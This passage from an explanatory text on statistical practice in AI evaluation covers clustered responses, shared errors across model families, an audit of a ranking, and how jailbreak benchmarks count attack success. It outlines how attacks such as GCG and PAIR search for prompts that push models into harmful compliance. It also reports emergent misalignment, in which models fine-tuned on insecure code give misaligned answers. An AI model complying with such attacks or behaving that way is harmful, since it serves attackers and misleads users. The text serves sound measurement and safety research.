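All the responses in one session share a conversation history, so forty questions in a single session are like forty sentences read by one participant. If a researcher runs each model twenty times and averages the results, the unit of analysis is the model, not the run.

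Lin regards every method for clustered data as highly unreliable when there are fewer than five models, and recommends describing the results without generalising beyond the models tested. Statistical models that estimate the variation between AI models need data from roughly twenty AI models. A researcher with only two or three can still compare them on a large sample of prompts, using paired differences. This comparison supports conclusions about new prompts, but not about new models.

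A thousand responses from one model all come from the same network with the same training history, as Lin explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027). Responses in fresh conversations may be independent draws from what that model tends to produce, so they can be used to estimate the model's own average. They don't represent the differences between people, and counting each one as a simulated participant makes confidence intervals too narrow. One model's responses also tend to vary less than people's do. In earlier work that Lin cites, simulated participants failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", in which the independent errors of many people cancel out.

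### Related models and shared errors

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors, because models in a family often share training data, methods and parameters. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family alone. Many are *fine-tuned*, made by training an existing model further, and others are *merged*, made by combining the parameters of several models. A leaderboard that includes all 143 has far fewer than 143 independent cases from this family.

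*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models in the same family refused and complied at more similar rates than models in different families, even across several generations. The pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for unnecessary refusals) because the paper had too few generations per family. If the pattern is real, testing a new version of a tested model adds less information about models in general than testing a model from an unrelated developer does.

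The largest study of shared errors covers more than 350 models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly, and calculated how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
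| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher when models shared a developer or a basic architecture. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors. More accurate models also agreed more often, even with different developers and architectures. Testing only the leading models from several companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems.

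Random choice is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated systems could agree more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models in their study to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared errors than expected. The excess was smaller between models whose writing had fewer patterns in common.

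Tieman and Markou compared 38 models in 703 pairs, so a single unusual model can affect the 37 pairs it belongs to. They therefore resampled whole models instead of pairs. Pairs with more different writing patterns tended to share fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, but the intervals from resampling models excluded zero on only four. Their overall interval treats the ten benchmarks as the units, although the same 38 models were tested on all of them, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether another set of models would show the same link.

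Shared errors reduce the value of consulting several models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the design-effect formula, three forecasters with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

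Majority voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was correct on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a different answer.

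Judges can also share errors with the models they assess. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company. A comparison between two models can therefore be biased even if both get the same prompts and judge.

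Models are not interchangeable, even when their accuracy is similar. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that such models disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions in MMLU-Pro. A study of several models provides more evidence than a study of one, but how much more depends on which models it includes.

### Correlations across models and within them

A relationship between models' averages can also be absent, or even reversed, among the prompts within each model. Suppose three models each answer three prompts, and a tester records the length of each model's reasoning and its unsafe rate:

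| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 words, 30% | 200 words, 20% | 300 words, 10% | 200 words, 20% |
| Medium | 300 words, 50% | 400 words, 40% | 500 words, 30% | 400 words, 40% |
| Large | 500 words, 70% | 600 words, 60% | 700 words, 50% | 600 words, 60% |

Longer reasoning goes with a higher unsafe rate across the three model averages (correlation 1), but with a lower unsafe rate within each model (correlation −1). Pooling the nine results gives a correlation of 0.6, which describes neither relationship. A developer who looked only at the averages might shorten a model's reasoning to make it safer, although the results within each model suggest the opposite. Even those results wouldn't prove that longer reasoning causes safer answers, since the prompts also differ in other ways.

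Real results also depend on the level of analysis. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared responses to the same question and found that, within most models, shorter reasoning was more often correct. Features of reasoning weren't consistently related to accuracy across models, because models have different styles. The researchers therefore calculated correlations within each model and looked for patterns that recurred in several models.

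*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model is more likely to be right when its repeated answers agree, using 265,000 responses, in sets of fifty, to 394 different questions. Within each model, questions with more agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer, though the correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. The pattern reversed between two models answering the same GPQA questions. On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's answers matched its most common answer, against 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1's most common answer was correct only 48% of the time, against 52% for the smaller model. Two models can't establish a general trend, but they show that agreement can be a useful signal within a model and still be a poor way to choose between models.

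### An audit of a ranking

A table that ranks many models encourages readers to compare every pair of rows. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models and then checked how much of the ranking was reliable. Each model listed the parts of each prompt, such as rules and conditions, two to five times. Sarkar scored the overlap between runs as the number of parts that appeared in both, divided by the number that appeared in either. If one run listed parts 1, 2 and 3 and another listed 2, 3 and 4, the overlap would be 2/4, or 0.5.

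To test the ranking, Sarkar used a cluster bootstrap over the prompts, scoring every model on each draw and sorting the table again. Using the same draw for all the models preserved the pairing. The last column shows how often each model kept its place over thousands of draws:

| Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Kept its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
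| Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

Last place was secure, but the evidence was too weak to determine which model was best. Keeping the same place is a strict test, since a model can drop one place and still be clearly better than those far below it. Even so, the models in the middle of the table are nearly tied.

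Some models failed to complete some runs, so the number of prompts differs between models, and this difference alone can create a gap in scores. MiniMax-M2.1 is far ahead of MiniMax-M2.7 in the table, but both had perfect scores on the only two prompts they both completed. In the other two families with two models each, the evidence about the effect of model size conflicts. On 18 shared prompts, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.38 lower than the smaller gpt-oss model, a clear difference. The larger Mistral model scored 0.06 higher than the smaller one, which could easily be chance.

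Sarkar also tested some combinations of prompt and model in more than one round. The published table uses the round with the larger time budget. Using the earliest round instead would change four of the eight rows, move three models to a different rank, and lower the share of combinations with identical results on every run from 27.6% to 20.5%. Both rules are reasonable, but Sarkar at first applied one without recording it.

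Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only the claim that gpt-oss-120b ranked last remained strongly supported. Sarkar withdrew a claim that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, because the testing program's 60-second time limit may have caused the failures. A claim about how many repeat runs are enough depended on whether a tolerance of 0.05 meant 5% or 0.05 of a part. The ranking was also a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than Ministral 3 8B but found 84% of the parts marked in the prompts, compared with 94% for the smaller model.

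The last assumption was that someone could repeat the study. About ten weeks after the measurements, Sarkar found that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 12B and MiniMax-M2.1, the two candidates for first place. Much of the audit was possible only because Sarkar had saved 293 of the original outputs.

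## What papers and developers report

Most readers have only a published score and the testers' description of it, without the saved outputs. They can tell what the score counts only if the description includes the prompts, the number of responses and the rules for combining them.

### Two early standards for jailbreak tests

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks and proposed a standard one. Their test has 510 harmful requests. An attack method turns each request into N *test cases*, which are prompts designed to make the model comply. The model answers each test case once, always choosing the most likely next word, and a classifier marks the answer as a success or failure. The attack success rate for a request is the share of its N test cases that succeed.

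The percentage is therefore a share of test cases, and is a share of requests only when N is 1. In the main text, the attack method determines N, and the rate is defined for one request with no rule for averaging over requests. The rule matters only if N differs between requests, and the notation suggests it doesn't.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, counts requests. For each of its 100 requests, an attack submits one final prompt, the model answers it at a temperature of zero, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack can try many other prompts before it settles on the final one. PAIR, for example, runs 30 searches of up to three rounds, so it can query the model 90 times per request. Chao and colleagues print the average number of queries beside most success rates:

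| Attack | Success on Vicuna | Queries per request | Success on Llama 2 7B | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 34 | 0% | 88 |
| GCG | 80% | 256,000 | 3% | 256,000 |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 2 | 90% | 25 |

GCG adds a string of characters to the request and improves that string over 500 steps, trying 512 variations at each. Its 80% and PAIR's 69% are both shares of 100 requests, but GCG used thousands of times as many queries. The count of two queries for random search also understates the effort, because it excludes the work of designing the template and finding a good starting point.

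The main results have no error bars. For 69 successes in 100 requests, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 60% to 78%. The interval for the 11-point gap between PAIR and GCG would run from −1 to 23 points if they had been tested on separate samples of requests. They were tested on the same requests, so a paired comparison might be more precise. Chao and colleagues publish the prompt, response and verdict for each request, so readers can make that comparison.

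Their results for defences also report an "attack success rate", but they measure it differently. They test each defence with the prompts that the attacks had already found against the undefended model, without running a new search. They note that this gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker who knew about the defence would adapt to it.

Reusing prompts may also make a defence look more effective than it is. Chao and colleagues describe one defence, a filter that blocks unnatural text, as effective only against GCG. PAIR produces ordinary prose, and its success rate on Vicuna stayed at 69% with the filter, but on GPT-3.5 it fell from 71% to 17%. One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 doesn't always respond in the same way to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. Prompts that were kept because they worked once would then succeed less often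 when retried, with or without a filter. Running the same prompts again without the filter would show how much of the fall is due to the defence.

### One attack on one model, with two success rates

GCG succeeded against Llama 2 7B 31.8% of the time in HarmBench and 3% of the time in JailbreakBench. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% Wilson interval for 3 successes in 100 has an upper limit of 8.5%. Chao and colleagues attribute JailbreakBench's lower rates for GCG mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

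Chao and colleagues tested the judges directly, using 200 jailbreak prompts and responses marked by three experts and 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones. HarmBench's classifier wrongly marked 26.8% of the harmless cases as successful attacks, compared with 11.6% for the judge that JailbreakBench uses. HarmBench also cuts off the model's response after 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench does so after 150. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases. They designed their own classifier to be less sensitive to length, so length probably explains less of the gap between the two tests.

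Dividing the 29 points between these causes would require running one test with the other's settings. Knowing that both figures are success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B isn't enough to compare them, even if both tests used one test case per request.

HarmBench's overall attack success rates also depend on the mix of requests. Copyright requests make up a quarter of its 400 text requests, and attacks succeed on them less often, partly because the model must reproduce the protected text for an attack to count as a success. For other requests, a clear attempt is enough, even if any code the model writes doesn't work. Leaving out the copyright requests would tend to raise a model's overall rate.

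Averaging over attacks also gives more weight to a type of attack that appears in several versions. Mazeika and colleagues rank models by the average success rate of many attacks against them, and three of the sixteen text attacks are versions of GCG. They also trained a model to resist GCG. It had the third-lowest average, but it improved less against attacks that work differently, such as PAIR. Counting the three versions of GCG as one family would probably make the model look less robust.

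### How conventions differ

The table below compares the two jailbreak tests with three 2026 studies: Li and colleagues' business tasks for AI agents; Zhou, Wen and colleagues' programming problems; and Nadaf's test of misaligned answers.

| Test | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Score for one prompt | Weights across prompts | What the headline percentage counts | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
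| HarmBench | 510 requests | One per test case; the attack determines the number of cases | Share of test cases that succeed | Not stated in the main text | Test cases | None beside the rates in the main text |
| JailbreakBench | 100 requests | One judged, after a search | Success or failure | Equal | Requests | None in the main results |
| Business tasks | 507 tasks | 20 | Mean, at least one success, or all successes | Equal | Attempts for the mean; tasks for the other rules | Standard errors |
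| Programming problems | 99 problems | Five under each of two sets of instructions | Mean | Equal | Attempts | Two intervals, for these problems and for new ones |
| Misaligned answers | 83 prompt clusters | 4 or 50 per training run | Mean | Equal for each cluster | Average rate over clusters | Interval from resampling clusters |

The older convention of generating one response per prompt at temperature zero takes little compute and makes results easier to reproduce, but it limits each prompt's score to 0% or 100%. Mazeika and colleagues adopted it for efficiency and because earlier papers had used it.

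The 2026 studies don't share a convention either, and readers can't convert one of these percentages into another without the data for each prompt.

### A rate needs its prompt set

A full description of the counting is of little use unless readers also know what the prompts were. The study that discovered *emergent misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues (2025), trained models to write insecure code and then asked them unrelated questions. Nadaf reports that the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 *pre-registered* questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

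Both percentages are correct, but neither is the model's general rate of misalignment. Testers may select questions for good reasons, such as wanting a small set that shows an effect clearly. But questions chosen because they produce striking answers will usually give a higher rate than questions chosen beforehand. The 6% is less prone to this bias, though it still describes 48 questions that researchers wrote, not a random sample of what users ask.

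The combined figure for the two sets depends on how it is calculated. If no question is in both sets, averaging over all 56 questions gives 8%, while averaging the two sets' figures gives 13%. If a tester collected 50 responses to each selected question and four to each of the others, as Nadaf did for a similar pair of sets, pooling the responses would give 15.5%.

Two studies can use the same questions and still not be comparable. Nadaf trained a smaller model on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and asked it their eight questions, with 400 responses per training condition. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the responses were misaligned. In a control condition that presented the insecure code as teaching material, the rate was 4.5% to 8.0%. Betley and colleagues had found that this framing largely removed the effect, but in Nadaf's study it produced slightly more misaligned answers.

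The studies also used different judges. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Nadaf gave the same instructions to an open model. Both judges rated alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate mostly measured how often it gave one particular score. A small change in the alignment threshold could therefore have had no effect or a very large one.

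Nadaf responds to these problems by naming the question set with every rate and refusing to compare rates from different sets, judges or units. Instead, each experiment has its own control. This is a good rule for research on what causes a behaviour, where the difference from the control matters most. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether a 6% rate is acceptable, because that decision depends on the rate itself.

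### What the public record leaves out

Batzner and colleagues found that, on average, only 30% of records in the Every Eval Ever repository included the number of samples behind a score. This average gives each of the 31 source formats equal weight. Without the sample count, a reader can't calculate even the simplest standard error.

A sample count can also mislead readers without a definition of "sample". In Inspect, the word means one attempt at a prompt, but other documents use it for the prompt itself. A test with 100 prompts and ten responses to each could therefore have a sample count of 100 or 1,000, and neither number alone is enough to calculate the correct standard error.

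Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. The records for 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum response length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the records never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work.

These settings don't include the number of responses per prompt or the rule for combining them. A record could therefore pass the check without showing whether "40%" refers to attempts or to prompts. A paper can also explain its counting fully and fail the check because it omits the maximum length. The 96.5% measures whether someone could rerun a test, which is related to but different from whether they can interpret its score.

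The percentage also depends on what is counted. A single decision by a leaderboard's operators not to state the temperature can add thousands of incomplete combinations. Reuel and colleagues found the temperature in 6.1% of combinations. Batzner and colleagues, who gave each format equal weight, found it in 23% of records on average. The two collections overlap but aren't identical, so weighting may explain only part of the difference.

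Missing responses can matter as much as missing settings. Batzner and colleagues reran a reasoning test from HELM on Pythia, an open model, and compared the results with the official records. The official responses were empty and had scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly above zero. The official score therefore came from a technical failure, which a count of empty responses would have revealed.

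An agent combines a model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what the testers measured. On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent test in the repository, switching from one scaffold to another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. A row labelled only "Claude Opus" doesn't identify the version or the scaffold.

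### Developers and independent testers

Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an independent tester had reported results. The independent testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

This comparison is fairer than one between all developers and all independent testers, because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks. But it covers only what reached the collection, which draws on testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. If a developer gives the temperature in a footnote and a volunteer copies only the table, the collection will lack that setting. Independent results are more likely to come directly from a testing program that records its settings automatically. The 0.0% shows that developers' results don't arrive in a form that others can check, but some developers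 may still disclose their settings elsewhere.

Readers can rarely compare a developer's result with anyone else's. In a collection of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure is encouraging, but the collection covers named benchmarks, so it may miss tests that developers write and run themselves.

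When several parties report results, the measured rate of disagreement depends on what is counted. Reuel and colleagues treat a difference of more than 5% as a disagreement. By this standard, the parties disagreed on 7.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark that more than one of them had reported. When the calculation included only metrics that several organisations had reported, they disagreed in 94 of 181 groups of scores, each on a single metric, or 51.9%. The second figure is more relevant to a reader who has two supposedly equivalent scores and wants to know whether they are likely to match.

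Even then, a difference above 5% doesn't show that either party made a mistake, because the threshold ignores chance variation. If a model is right half the time and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, and two testers each collect one response per question on the same 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, even though they used identical methods. With 1,000 questions, this would happen about once in 600 comparisons. A fixed threshold therefore flags too many disagreements on small tests and can miss real ones on large tests.

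### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have started to describe what evaluators should disclose. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on a voluntary draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, which builds on NIST's draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Canada's innovation department, ISED, sets out broader principles for disclosure in a post titled *What information should AI evaluators share?*

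| Subject | NIST draft | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Existing automated tests, mostly of ability | Evaluations in general |
| Responses per prompt | A setting that balances cost and uncertainty | Several, with the number documented | Explain whether the test represents one attempt or many |
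| Uncertainty | Considers both the luck of the responses and the choice of prompts | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals in almost all cases |
| Detailed results | Consider reporting results for each prompt | Keep full logs of responses and judgements | Share as much as is safe |

The network's guide is the most explicit about the rule for combining responses. It says that the mean, a majority vote and pass@k measure different things, and it tells evaluators to document which one they used. It also recommends average scores for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But it gives no similar advice on weighting prompts and categories or on handling prompts that resemble each other, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still publish a category average that counts shared prompts twice.

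The guide's scope is a more serious limit for safety testing. It excludes attempts to get around a model's safeguards (including automated refusal tests), tests of agents, and tests of how models tend to behave. Most of the attack success rates and unsafe rates that developers publish come from these kinds of tests. The guide's advice on counting would work for them too, and the network accepts that many of the guide's practices apply to agents, but testers can't cite it as an agreed standard for jailbreaks.

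The network also warns evaluators, who often adjust their instructions to get the best performance from a model, against doing so on the prompts that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the prompts for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test. A benchmark with 500 prompts would then supply only 100 to 150 for the published score. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 4.1 to 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for all 500. A report that gives only the benchmark's full size would make the score look about twice as precise as it is.

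ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. It explains the interval in terms of repeating the test with different but similar questions, so the interval is for what NIST's later publication AI 800-3 calls generalized accuracy.

When two models answer the same prompts, a paired comparison can show a clear difference between them even if their intervals overlap. This qualifies ISED's advice that if a second model scores 87, the two intervals overlap and there may be no statistical reason to consider it better. Testers should therefore report an interval for the difference, or publish enough data for someone else to calculate it.

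ISED also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and explain how they calculated their measures, with an equation or code if necessary. An equation would show the weights that the network's guide doesn't mention. ISED advises against publishing successful attack techniques, questions about dangerous weapons, and test sets that could end up in training data, and suggests sharing descriptions and other information about the data instead. Evaluators can nearly always include the number of prompts, responses and clusters, since these counts don't help anyone build a weapon or break a safeguard.

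The main dispute over NIST's draft is about repeated responses. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of responses mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It calls for multiple runs to be a basic requirement, because one run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second because it doesn't know which tasks those will be. The comment also calls for evaluators to report how much the results for each task vary.

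The study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. It found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. The study calls these findings preliminary because it used few benchmarks.

The argument against a strict requirement is that five runs cost five times as much as one, and the network acknowledges that independent evaluators often have limited resources. Repeated runs also add little precision to an average score when most prompts give the same result each time. But the Princeton researchers want to measure consistency, which requires more than one response to the same prompt, however many prompts there are. A reasonable compromise is to require repeated runs for claims about reliability or rare failures and make them optional for claims about average performance.

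Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. The network's guide still cited the January version in July. NIST (2026) has since opened a separate evaluation framework, NIST AI 200-2, for comment from 7 August to 6 October.

### A sentence that names the unit

Long reporting forms have a poor record. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have rarely adopted such documentation, partly because it makes them enter the same information several times. The essentials of counting, however, fit into one sentence. For the four harmful prompts, it could read:

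> The share of unsafe responses averaged 27.5% across 4 harmful prompts, with a standard error of 18 percentage points. The average gives each prompt equal weight, and the standard error treats each prompt as a separate cluster. There were 60 responses, 10 to each of three prompts and 30 to the fourth.

This sentence gives the number of prompts and responses, the rule for combining responses (the average share), the weights (equal) and the clusters (one per prompt). A full report would also name the test, the model version and the judge. If the tester had written prompts A and B from one template, they would belong to one cluster, and the tester would have to report three clusters. The tester should add that four prompts are too few to give a useful estimate for other harmful requests.

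The same data require a different description for each of the other five rates:

| Rate | Description |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 of 4 prompts got an unsafe response more than half the time |
| 40% | The average of the fraud rate (30%) and the weapons rate (50%), with one prompt in both categories |
| 45% | 27 of 60 responses were unsafe, and 30 of the 60 were to one prompt |
| 56.7% | 51 of 90 pairs of a response and a category were unsafe |
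| 75% | 3 of 4 prompts got at least one unsafe response in 10 or more tries |

Describing what a figure counts can expose a mistake before publication. A tester who writes "51 of 90 pairs of a response and a category" will probably notice that there were only 60 responses. The description of the 75% also shows that the prompts didn't all have the same number of tries.

In JailbreakBench, PAIR obtained a harmful response from Vicuna for 69 of 100 equally weighted requests, after an average of 34 queries per request, with one final response judged for each. The published figures leave out only the clusters and the error bar. To describe HarmBench's 31.8% in the same detail, a reader would also need the number of test cases per request.

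Developers who report dozens of scores don't need to repeat the whole sentence for each one. They can put the shared parts in a table caption and add columns for the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the standard error. If one row uses a different rule, such as at least one success in ten tries, they should state it in the row's label.
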